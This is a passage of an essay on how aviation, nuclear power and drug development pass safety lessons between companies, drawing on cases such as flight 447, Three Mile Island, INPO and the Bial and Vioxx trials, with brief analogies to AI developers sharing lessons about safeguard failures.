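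This arrangement deals well with one bad probe. On flight 447, all three probes iced up within seconds. The computers detected the problem and switched modes as Airbus had intended, which left the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable speeds. The screen showed a series of messages about the consequences, but none identified the speed readings as the cause. The BEA recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning. The BEA's simulation suggested that the aircraft would have stayed close to its altitude if the pilot had made no inputs, although it would have rolled slowly to the left.

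Voting can make things worse when two sensors fail in the same way, because the computer accepts their matching readings and rejects the correct reading from a third. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 on a check flight stalled and crashed off Perpignan in France, killing all seven people on board. The sensors at fault measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew did not know that ice had blocked the sensors. Code7700, a website for pilots, quotes the BEA's finding that two of them had stuck at almost identical values.

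### Lufthansa 1829 and the 737 MAX

Six years later, two stuck sensors had the opposite effect. In normal operation, an Airbus's flight computers prevent its pilots from stalling it. They compare the measured angle of attack with a limit called alpha prot. If the angle exceeds the limit while a pilot is flying by hand, the computers lower the nose, even if the pilot is pulling back on the sidestick. The limit falls as the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) rises, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle when flying faster.

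On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 with 109 passengers, left Bilbao for Munich in the rain. Eight minutes after departure, the first angle-of-attack sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees, and a minute later the second stuck at 4.6, according to the Aviation Safety Network. These readings were harmless at first, but as the aircraft climbed and its Mach number rose, the angle-of-attack limit fell to the stuck values.

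Shortly before the aircraft reached 31,000 feet, the co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display and disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft began to descend, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the German investigator, the BFU. The computers were reacting to a stall that wasn't happening. *OEB Alpha Prot*, a thread on a pilots' forum, reproduces a warning that descending can make the problem worse, because the angle-of-attack limit keeps falling if the Mach number rises, so the computers keep pushing the nose down. In the worst case, even pulling the sidestick all the way back won't stop them.

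The aircraft lost 4,000 feet. The crew of flight 1829 eventually regained control by switching off one of the three units that process air data. The computers had already rejected another, the one connected to the working sensor. According to an explanation quoted by SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, losing a second unit put the aircraft into alternate law, which removed the faulty protection. Losing the same protection had left the pilots of flight 447 exposed.

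Airbus knew of the danger before this flight. By December 2012, the A320 family, which includes the A321, had an emergency procedure for blocked angle-of-attack probes. The procedure required pilots to keep one air data unit on and turn two off (EASA, 2012). In December 2014, Airbus sent a new warning to every airline that flew the family.

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions these engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS read the angle of attack from one sensor, although the aircraft had two. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to lower the nose. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with switches on their controls, but if the reading stayed high, it started again a few seconds later.

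A single sensor gave a false high reading on both a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. MCAS forced each aircraft into repeated dives, and the pilots eventually could not pull out, WHYY reported in *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Both companies had written software that lowered the nose in response to the angle of attack, and both had underestimated what a false reading could do. The Airbus software acted on false readings only if two sensors stuck at similar angles, whereas one faulty sensor was enough on the 737 MAX. Airbus had also given pilots a written procedure for handling the failure. Boeing had concealed the existence of MCAS from 737 MAX pilots, according to the congressional report quoted by World of Aviation.

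Boeing had time to learn from Lufthansa 1829, because the BFU published its interim report in March 2015, two years before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. The dates don't show whether anyone at Boeing considered the incident. A reader of the report could have learned that a false angle-of-attack reading can cause stall protection to put an aircraft into a dive, and that pilots need a quick way to switch the protection off.

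Boeing could, however, have avoided its most basic mistake, relying on one sensor, without Airbus's experience. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee noted in its *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) that this went against long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, reported that the committee found engineering failures, deception by the company and errors in government oversight. A company that does not follow an existing rule may not make much better use of a rival's incident report. The 737 MAX is therefore weak evidence that manufacturers fail to learn from each other, although it does show that having the right information is not enough to prevent such mistakes.

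The probe case suggests that lessons spread more easily when they concern a specific part. Regulators could order action on a named part in named aircraft, and every airline knew whether the order applied. The lesson of Lufthansa 1829 was partly a design principle, and a warning to A320 operators does not oblige Boeing to act. AI companies rarely use the same safeguards from the same supplier, so most of the lessons they could learn from one another are also about design principles.

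After the crashes, the FAA required MCAS to read both sensors. If they disagree, the software can't tell which is wrong, so the sensible response is for it to switch itself off. It would still have trouble if both sensors stuck at the same false angle, as two of Lufthansa's nearly did.

### How aviation pools what it knows

Aviation spreads such lessons in three main ways, the oldest of which is the independent investigation. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the treaty that created the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, governments investigate accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. Flight 447 crashed in international waters, so France led because the aircraft was registered there. Investigators from Brazil, the United States, Britain, Germany and Senegal took part, and Airbus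 made test flights to help explain the stall. The BEA made 41 recommendations to authorities in several countries. It could not force anyone to adopt them, but it published its reasoning for every manufacturer and airline to read.

Newswav reports that a Paris court has found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter over the crash of flight 447, and that Airbus has said it will appeal. The prospect of a trial could make companies less willing to record near misses, because prosecutors may later read the records. It could also make companies act sooner after a near miss.

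Confidential reporting is meant to remove this fear for individuals. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) followed in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names and publishes what it learns. NASA has no power to punish them, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

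Voluntary reports are good at revealing new kinds of problem, but they are a poor measure of how common those problems are. For example, the BEA reported that one airline outside France searched its A330 recordings back to June 2006 and found 14 losses of speed readings. Its crews had noticed and reported only four of them.

Pooled flight data can fix part of this. Since 2007, the FAA and American airlines have run the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, which combines crews' reports with data from the aircraft's own recorders. The recorders also capture uneventful flights, so analysts can calculate how often problems occur. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but can't look up a named competitor, which protects airlines from embarrassment and encourages them to take part. Outsiders therefore can't use the data to rank airlines. The Future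 of Life Institute attempts roughly that kind of ranking for AI companies, with much poorer information.

The FAA says that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint programme with the industry that studied past accidents and agreed on fixes. Sharing probably explains a good part of the fall, since the team based its fixes on everyone's accidents. But its effect is hard to isolate, because airlines were also installing better terrain warnings and replacing old aircraft over the same years, and no comparable group of airlines went without the shared lessons. ASIAS can't have caused much of the fall, because it began only in 2007.

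Pooled data achieves little if nobody acts on it, as a more recent accident shows. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then searched existing records and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The FAA permanently closed the stretch of helicopter route near the airport only after the collision.

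## Nuclear power: many reactor designs in America, few in France

The FAA had years of near-miss records from Reagan National but acted on them only after the collision. American nuclear companies made a similar mistake in the 1970s and lost a reactor as a result. Nuclear power also helps show how much variety in design is worth having, because the United States built many reactor designs and France built few.

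An American utility bought its reactor from one of four manufacturers and hired one of about a dozen engineering firms to design the rest of the plant, including the control room. By 1979 the country had 72 operating reactors, nearly all of them custom-built. France had one national utility, EDF, and one reactor supplier, Framatome. Grubler's *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* recounts how France built 58 reactors, starting in the early 1970s. They came in three sizes, and the magazine Invention & Technology remarked that France had in effect "built the same three plants over and over".

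America's variety of reactor designs was a poor experiment. Four manufacturers and a dozen engineering firms could be paired in 48 ways, which works out to one or two plants per pairing. The plants also had different owners, sites and crews, so a plant's design was only one possible reason for poor performance.

### A warning that stopped at the manufacturer

Most of these reactors keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. A tank called the pressurizer controls the pressure, and a relief valve on top opens if the pressure gets too high. If the valve sticks open, water escapes and the pressure falls. Eventually water elsewhere in the system starts to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer. Operators who judge the water supply by the level in that tank will think the reactor has too much water when it is running short.

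Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio made this mistake in September 1977. The relief valve stuck open, the water level rose while the pressure fell, and they cut back the emergency cooling. They were lucky, because the reactor was at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes they stopped the leak by closing a backup valve.

On 28 March 1979 the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). A light in the control room showed that a signal had been sent to close the relief valve, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water escaped for more than two hours, and the core was wrecked. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On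 The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

Three people saw the danger before the accident. Thirteen months earlier, a senior B&W engineer wrote that if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power, core damage was "quite possible, perhaps probable". He urged the company to send operators clear instructions. B&W employees passed memos on the subject to one another, according to exhibits from a Kemeny Commission hearing (1979), but the company sent no instructions. In January 1978, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, raised the risk of operator error, but the NRC didn't tell the utilities. In April 1978, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, sent B&W a similar analysis. B&W took nine months to reply and never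 passed the concern on to its customers. Relief valves had stuck open at B&W plants nine times before the accident, and according to the Kemeny Commission, B&W had not told its customers.

A warning might not have got far at Three Mile Island anyway. The plant gave reports from other plants to analysts who had no nuclear background and no instructions on what to look for. Their summaries could take months to reach the training department and then go unread for several more months. The department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants.

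This lesson was lost mainly because nobody had the job of getting the warning to the people who needed it. Variety in design can't explain the failure, since Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had the same make of reactor, and B&W's engineer saw at once that the danger applied to other plants. The relief valve had even stuck open at Three Mile Island itself a year before the accident, and staff responded by installing the light that later misled the operators. If staff can fail to learn from a near miss at their own plant, making all plants identical won't be enough. Variety may still have made things a little worse, because someone sorting through reports from 72 different plants has to work out which ones apply.

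Another problem, which no comparison between manufacturers would have exposed, was that companies and the regulator had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe. A federal study in 1974 had found that small leaks were much more likely and could be just as harmful. It implied that an accident like Three Mile Island should be expected within the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had run by 1979 (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC had made no systematic use of the study.

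### INPO: private grades and shared reports

Later in 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police one another. This was in their own interest, because another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since.

Members have to report equipment failures and other events to INPO, whose staff look for those that could happen elsewhere. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) counted more than 2,000 reports a year, or 30 to 40 from each plant, typically filed within 50 days of the event. All members can read the reports. For example, when one plant found scratches inside a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, others could inspect their own generators before they failed.

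For the most serious lessons, INPO issues recommendations that every member must act on, and its inspectors check whether they have. B&W and the NRC had no such step in 1978. On one visit, inspectors following up an earlier recommendation found a transformer that was likely to fail catastrophically.

INPO inspects each plant about every two years with a team of 15 to 20 people, some of them borrowed from other utilities. It grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 and gives the grade privately to the utility's chief executive. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credited INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and to tough, private peer reviews, rather than to fines or public embarrassment. If a company doesn't respond, INPO can go to the company's board and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to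 do so.

The utilities' joint insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, adds to the pressure. It sees INPO's inspection reports, and the results affect members' premiums. A suspended member could have trouble getting insurance at all.

The public doesn't see the inspection reports, and members promise not to use them for commercial advantage. INPO argues in its chapter of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* that plant staff wouldn't speak frankly otherwise. Aviation's data pools hide airlines' names for much the same reason. The regulator publishes its own assessments, but they show much less of the difference between plants. According to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026), it put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, so outsiders know that nearly all plants are good enough but not which are best.

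American plants run better than they did in the early 1980s, when a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. Each automatic shutdown is a kind of near miss, since something upset the plant enough to trigger its protection. By 2007, a typical plant produced more than 91% of its maximum output, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' total radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level.

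It is harder to say how much of this is due to INPO. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare. The regulator also tightened its rules over the same years, and operators gained experience. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. I would expect a body that makes every plant act on every other plant's failures to have had some such effect, but the estimate of its size depends on the model.

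Accidents themselves are too rare to settle the matter. American reactors have run for very roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another accident on that scale. Suppose the risk had never changed. The chance that the only such accident in about 4,900 reactor-years would fall within the first 400 is

400 ÷ 4,900 ≈ 8%.

The record suggests that the plants have become safer, but by the usual standards it doesn't prove it.

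INPO has also missed problems. Its regular inspections did not prevent the damage at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten deep into the reactor's steel lid. INPO blamed a weak safety culture at the plant and told every other plant to study the case.

The arrangement may not survive a new generation of companies. Camacho reports that of nine firms in a federal programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, and another said it was too early to commit to a system built around large conventional plants. Meanwhile the NRC plans to cut back its own inspections, which makes it more important that new companies join INPO voluntarily. The NRC's chair has defended the cuts by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and has also called INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

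AI developers have the same selfish reason to cooperate as the utilities did, since one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all of them. But most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and lost nothing by helping a utility in another state. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a rival might also learn how a model works from a detailed report of how its safeguard failed.

### Cracked pipes in the French reactors

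Lessons passed from one plant to another much more easily in France. On 21 October 2021 EDF told the French regulator, ASN, that a routine ten-year inspection had found signs of damage in pipes at Civaux 1, one of the country's four newest and largest reactors. The pipes belong to the system that injects emergency cooling water. EDF shut the second reactor at Civaux in November and found similar signs there.

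On 15 December laboratory tests showed that the damage was stress corrosion, in which a metal under strain cracks as it corrodes. EDF (2021) announced that it would shut the other two reactors of the same design, at Chooz, on 16 and 18 December. All four were out of service within two months of the first report, whereas operators at Three Mile Island had still not been told the lesson of Davis-Besse after 18 months. By the end of January the affected reactors listed in ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2* (2022) also included Penly 1, which belongs to an older series of smaller reactors.

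The speed had a drawback. In May 2022 EDF had twelve reactors shut down for corrosion inspections (EDF, 2022). In August, 32 of the country's 56 reactors were offline for maintenance or corrosion checks (AFP, via SpaceWar, 2022). EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* records output of 279 terawatt-hours for the year. That was 81.7 terawatt-hours, or 23%, less than in 2021, and the drop came as Russia was cutting gas supplies to Europe and electricity prices were rising sharply.

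Corrosion caused only part of the loss. ASN pointed out that EDF had already planned a major overhaul of its reactors and had postponed other maintenance during the pandemic. The cracks also didn't cause an accident. But a country with many unrelated designs probably wouldn't have had to inspect so many reactors for the same fault at once.

The differences among France's reactors proved useful. EDF checked reactors from all four of its series and found no stress corrosion in the pipes it examined at Chinon B3, one of the smaller reactors. ASN reported that the inspections showed pipe layout and stresses from heating were the main factors in the corrosion, which allowed EDF to work out which reactors were most at risk. If all 56 reactors had had the same pipes, EDF would have had less to compare and might have had to repair every reactor.

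An AI company that serves one model to all its customers is somewhat like France with its few reactor designs. A flaw in the model's safeguards affects every customer at once, and if the company has to withdraw the model, they all lose it. But the company can repair every copy in days, whereas EDF took until the end of 2023 to replace the pipes in its most exposed 1,300-megawatt series.

### When trying several designs pays off

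The economists David and Rothwell (1996), in *Standardization, diversity and learning*, treat the choice between the American and French approaches as a trade-off between two kinds of learning. A country that builds several designs can find out which is best, while a country that repeats one design gets better at building it. One solution is to try several designs first and then standardise on the best one.

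As a simplified example, suppose a country builds four reactors now and more later. Each design is equally likely to have a basic cost of 90 or 110, and nobody knows which until someone builds a reactor of that design. Every earlier reactor of the same design lowers the cost of the next by 2, up to a total reduction of 10.

| Strategy | Expected cost of the first four reactors | Expected cost of each later reactor, after all the learning |
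|---|---|---|
| Repeat one design from the start | 388 | 90 |
| Try four designs, then repeat the cheapest | 400 | about 81 |
| Try four designs, then repeat one at random | 400 | 90 |

Trying four designs costs 12 more at first, because the builders get no practice. The country recovers this by the fourth later reactor, since there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one of the four designs is cheap. If the designs differed less, with basic costs of 98 and 102, it would need 18 later reactors to break even. Variety is therefore worth most when the designs differ a lot and the country still has many reactors to build.

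The last row of the table illustrates the American problem. A country that tries four designs and doesn't compare them pays the extra 12, plus another 18 while it catches up on practice, and gets nothing in return. China was buying reactors from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian suppliers when Rothwell (2001) wrote *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*. Rothwell argued that this could be a sensible first stage, but only if China had a programme for learning from the differences. It might also need to run the plants for a while before choosing.

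The example is too optimistic about safety. In it, building one reactor is enough to learn its true cost, but running one for a few years reveals almost nothing about its risk of a serious accident. A country could standardise on the design with the best safety record and have picked only the luckiest. AI developers have the same difficulty with rare, severe harms, though they can quickly learn which safeguards annoy users or fail against common tricks.

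### What standardisation did for costs

The best evidence on standardisation concerns construction costs. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) compares American and French reactors. In France, the cost of building a kilowatt of capacity, excluding interest, rose from about €920 for reactors finished in 1980 to €2,200 for those finished in 2000. In the United States, it rose from about €600 for a reactor finished in 1972 to €8,500 for one finished in 1989. These figures are extremes, and the two countries differed in much besides the number of designs, so the gap does not measure the effect of standardisation.

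Their statistical analysis tries to separate the causes. Having fewer designs under construction at once shortened building times, which lowered costs. Experience also lowered costs, but the effect was clear only when the same engineering firm had built the same model before. A firm gained no clear benefit from a rival's experience, even with the same model. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that companies will learn from one another's designs without a body like INPO to make them.

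Lester and McCabe (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing*, found that American plants performed considerably worse in operation because the country had several reactor types and relatively few sites with more than one reactor.

Neither study measured safety, and low cost is a poor measure of it. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that costs rose as a country accumulated nuclear patents. They think this is because most nuclear innovation has aimed to make reactors safer, which also makes them more expensive. A standard design may therefore be cheap partly because it leaves out the latest safety improvements.

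## Drugs: when one company's trial goes wrong and its rivals have similar compounds

A drug company whose trial injures someone can't inspect its rivals' drugs the way EDF could inspect its other reactors after finding cracked pipes at Civaux, because EDF owned them all. Several companies often test drugs that act on the same target in the body, and each keeps most of its results to itself. After an injury, all of them need to know whether the harm comes from one molecule or is a class effect, meaning that any drug acting on that target could cause it. AI developers face a similar question when someone gets past a competitor's safeguards, but in medicine a regulator often holds enough of the companies' files to look for an answer.

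### A death in Rennes

In 2015 the Portuguese company Bial began testing BIA 10-2474, a possible painkiller, on healthy volunteers in Rennes, France. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Companies had developed more than ten FAAH inhibitors, hoping to treat pain, anxiety and other conditions. None had reached the market, often because they didn't work well enough.

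Bial's contractor, Biotrial, raised the dose in steps. By the end of 2015, 84 people had taken the drug without serious harm, some in single doses of up to 100 mg and others in ten daily doses of up to 20 mg. On 6 January 2016 six more volunteers began taking 50 mg a day. According to the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (2016), written by twelve independent experts for ANSM, the French medicines regulator, one volunteer went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day, and Biotrial gave the other five their next dose the following morning without waiting for the first volunteer's brain scan. The first volunteer died, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms, including headaches, poor coordination and memory problems.

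Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, suspended dosing in two trials of its own FAAH inhibitor, although it had no reports of serious harm in either. Pfizer's FAAH inhibitor was also on hold, according to Scrip's *French Trial Tragedy*.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was well placed to compare the drugs. Companies must give the agency laboratory and animal data before testing a drug on people in the United States, so it already had files on the FAAH inhibitors under study there. The FDA announced that it was reviewing their safety, Drug Discovery and Development reported. Bial had no American trials, but the French and European regulators shared information about its drug, BIA 10-2474. In August the FDA concluded that the drug had a "unique toxicity" that did not extend to the rest of the class, according to CenterWatch, a news site about clinical trials.

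### How the rivals' drugs narrowed down the cause

The FDA announced its conclusion without publishing the comparison behind it. ANSM's committee explained its reasoning in detail, and much of that reasoning depended on the other companies' drugs.

The committee first considered whether blocking FAAH had caused the injuries. Other companies' drugs had blocked the enzyme too, some of them irreversibly and at high repeated doses, and nobody had reported similar brain damage. In Bial's own trial, a dose of 5 mg had blocked FAAH almost completely, and other volunteers had taken 20 mg every day for ten days without neurological harm. A larger dose could hardly block the enzyme any further, so the injuries probably came from the extra drug acting on something else.

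FAAH belongs to a family of about 300 enzymes called serine hydrolases. Pfizer's drug affected other enzymes only at about 14,000 times the concentration needed to block FAAH. For Bial's drug, BIA 10-2474, the figure was only 50 to 100 times. Bial had also tested its drug on only three other members of the family, compared with about twenty for Pfizer's. The committee concluded that Bial's drug had most likely built up in the brain and attached to something other than FAAH.

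It also considered whether the six volunteers had something unusual in common. About 38% of people carry a second form of FAAH, for example, but the chance that six random people all carry it is 0.38⁶, or about 3 in 1,000.

Differences in dosing confounded the comparison with other companies. Bial's trial reached ten times the dose that fully blocked FAAH in humans, and Biotrial went from 20 mg to 50 mg, a bigger jump than the doublings at the start. The committee noted that other companies, unlike Bial, had revised later doses based on what they learned from their volunteers. A less selective drug might have done no harm if Bial had stopped at 10 mg. The comparison therefore cleared the rivals' drugs as their owners were using them, but it couldn't show how much of the harm came from the molecule and how much from the dose.

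The committee had only inferred that the drug hit other enzymes. In 2017 van Esbroeck, Janssen and colleagues looked for them directly, in *Activity-based protein profiling reveals off-target proteins*. They exposed human cells to either Bial's drug or Pfizer's, then added a chemical tag that sticks only to working serine hydrolases. If an enzyme didn't pick up the tag, the drug had blocked it. Of the about 60 enzymes they could measure, Pfizer's drug blocked FAAH and one close relative. Bial's also blocked several others, many of which process fats.

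The researchers then treated human nerve cells with each drug at about 20 times its peak concentration in clinical trials. Bial's drug altered the levels of 54 of the 161 fatty substances they measured. Pfizer's caused fewer changes, mostly the ones they expected from blocking FAAH.

Van Esbroeck and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't prove the extra enzymes caused the injuries. One of them, PNPLA6, is an obvious candidate because other researchers have linked it to nerve damage from organophosphates, a group of chemicals that includes some pesticides. But blocking half of its activity took more than four times the drug's peak concentration in the volunteers' blood, so it could have mattered only if the drug had built up in the brain. Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues still described the mechanism as conjectural a decade after the trial, in *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty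 acid amide hydrolase inhibition* (2026).

Janssen and Pfizer needed to know only whether their own volunteers were in danger, not the mechanism of the harm, and later trials support the FDA's answer. In four trials that Couttas and colleagues list, about 400 people took Janssen's drug or Pfizer's (by then under another owner), and none of the recorded serious events resembled the brain damage in Rennes. By the rule of three, the risk at those doses is probably below 1%. Bial's drug had injured or killed five of the six people who took 50 mg a day, and a few hundred people are enough to show a difference that large.

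Pfizer had also made the laboratory comparison possible by publishing its results. Mario van der Stelt, one of the study's senior authors, told BioWorld that the team chose Pfizer's drug because its data were public. Those data included a failed trial in arthritis patients, which a company might easily have kept quiet.

### What a comparison might have shown beforehand

ANSM's committee found that animals in Bial's tests had generally tolerated BIA 10-2474 less well than other FAAH inhibitors. Researchers had to put down several monkeys given very high doses, and a few animals had damage to the brain or nerves. The committee didn't think this should have stopped the trial. It cautioned that anyone who searches a large file of animal tests after an accident will nearly always find something that looks like a warning.

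Cohen, van Smeden and Webb (2021), in *De-risking Clinical Trials*, were less forgiving. They sorted the animal findings by the drug's concentration in the blood. Most drugs cause mild side effects first and serious ones only at higher concentrations, but with this drug the two alternated, so researchers couldn't rely on mild symptoms appearing before serious ones. Cohen and his colleagues argued that Bial should have stopped raising the dose once the drug fully blocked FAAH. They tried to use only what Bial had known before the trial, though they already knew its outcome.

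They had read Bial's investigator's brochure, the confidential summary that a company gives to the doctors running a trial. When they asked to publish it, Bial refused and threatened legal action. They recommended that companies always release such files immediately after a trial causes serious harm.

ANSM's committee wanted access sooner, and called for a debate on opening up data from early trials so that the people approving a new trial could compare it with earlier trials of similar drugs. A reviewer with the rivals' animal results might have asked why Bial's monkeys were faring worse. The reviewer might also have let the trial go ahead, as the committee probably would have, but with smaller steps between doses.

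### Rofecoxib and celecoxib

Doctors in Rennes could see that something extraordinary had happened, because healthy young and middle-aged people rarely develop brain damage within a week of one another. But many people who take painkillers would have heart attacks anyway, so the only way to find out whether a drug causes them is to count them and compare the total with the number in a suitable group.

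Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach. At the end of the 1990s, Merck's rofecoxib (Vioxx) and a competitor, celecoxib (Celebrex, later owned by Pfizer), acted mainly on COX-2 to relieve pain with less risk to the stomach.

Pharmacologists had reason to fear a class effect. COX-2 also helps the body make a substance that discourages blood clots, while COX-1 helps make one that encourages them. A drug that blocks only COX-2 could therefore make clots more likely. Blocking the target was the main suspected cause of harm here, unlike in the FAAH case, where the rivals' drugs had shown that it was probably not the cause.

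Large trials of both drugs, published in 2000, were designed mainly to test whether they were easier on the stomach. The rofecoxib trial, VIGOR, found more heart attacks in people taking the drug, while the celecoxib trial, CLASS, found no significant increase. The trials differed in almost every other way too, so these results could not establish that celecoxib was safer.

| | VIGOR | CLASS |
|---|---|---|
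| Drug and daily dose | Rofecoxib, 50 mg | Celecoxib, 800 mg |
| Compared with | Naproxen | Ibuprofen or diclofenac |
| Patients | Rheumatoid arthritis | Mostly osteoarthritis |
| Low-dose aspirin, which protects the heart | Not allowed | Allowed, and about a fifth took it |
| Heart attacks | 0.4%, against 0.1% on naproxen | No significant difference |

Merck suggested that rofecoxib was harmless and that naproxen had protected the heart, much as aspirin does. VIGOR couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group, and CLASS couldn't test it because none of its patients took naproxen. In 2013 the Coxib and traditional NSAID Trialists' Collaboration pooled hundreds of trials and estimated that, compared with placebo, COX-2 drugs raised the rate of major vascular events by about 37% and diclofenac raised it by about 41%. Diclofenac, which some patients in CLASS's comparison group took,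 was therefore probably about as risky as celecoxib.

VIGOR and CLASS had no placebo groups, so Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001) used placebo groups from earlier aspirin trials. They compared the heart attack rate in those groups, 0.52% a year, with 0.74% for rofecoxib in VIGOR and 0.80% for celecoxib in CLASS. Both drugs looked worse than placebo. But the people in the aspirin trials didn't have arthritis, and rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk of heart attack, so this comparison could not settle whether the drugs raised the risk either.

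In 2004, researchers testing whether the drugs prevented growths in the bowel reported results from trials with placebo groups. In Merck's trial, people on 25 mg of rofecoxib a day had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that September. Less than three months later, a similar trial of celecoxib found serious cardiovascular events in 1.0% of people on placebo, 2.3% on 400 mg a day and 3.4% on 800 mg. Together, the results suggested a risk shared by the whole class of drugs. But another celecoxib trial, which gave 400 mg in one daily dose instead of two, found events in 2.5% of people on the drug and 1.9% on placebo, a difference that could easily be chance.

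The FDA had all of these results and still couldn't rank the drugs by risk. In 2005 it decided that the whole class carried a higher risk, and it required strong warnings on celecoxib and most older anti-inflammatory painkillers. A single reviewer with every file had been able to distinguish between the FAAH inhibitors within seven months, but the painkiller files were inadequate because no company had compared the two drugs directly in a long enough trial.

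A health insurer's records allowed a more direct comparison. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues (2005) studied about 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente in California who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers. The odds of a serious heart event were 1.59 times as high for people taking rofecoxib as for those taking celecoxib, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.32. Because one insurer had recorded everyone's heart attacks in the same way, the study avoided many of the differences between VIGOR and CLASS. Doctors might have given one drug to sicker patients, but they had less reason to do so than with most pairs of drugs, because both had the same selling point.

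### What PRECISION settled

The FDA allowed Pfizer to keep selling celecoxib on condition that it paid for a trial of the drug's effects on the heart. Nissen, Yeomans and colleagues (2016) reported the results in *Cardiovascular Safety of Celecoxib, Naproxen, or Ibuprofen for Arthritis*. The trial, called PRECISION, randomly assigned 24,081 people with arthritis and a raised risk of heart disease to one of the three drugs. Over an average of nearly three years, 2.3% of the celecoxib group had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen.

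Celecoxib's rate was 0.93 times naproxen's, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.13. Its true rate could therefore plausibly be up to 13% higher than naproxen's, but not 33% higher, the most the researchers had decided in advance to accept. Celecoxib also caused fewer serious stomach and bowel problems than either of the other two drugs.

The result is reassuring for someone choosing between these three drugs at ordinary doses. But patients took an average of 209 mg of celecoxib a day, about half the lowest dose that had raised the risk in the bowel trial. PRECISION had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether all three drugs were somewhat harmful, and it couldn't test rofecoxib, which was no longer on the market. Sixty-nine per cent of patients stopped taking their assigned drug during the trial, and 27% dropped out of follow-up. When patients stop taking their assigned drugs, differences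 between the groups shrink, which makes it easier for a trial to find that one drug is no worse than another. The researchers got much the same answer when they counted only events during or soon after treatment, but the people who keep taking a drug may be the ones it suits.

The evidence suggests that rofecoxib and celecoxib carry the same kind of risk, and that rofecoxib carried more of it at the doses people took. Researchers needed twelve years after rofecoxib's withdrawal to learn this much. PRECISION recorded 389 events in its celecoxib and naproxen groups, enough to detect a 50% higher risk with one drug than the other. Reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 3,500 events.

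### The reaction that nobody published

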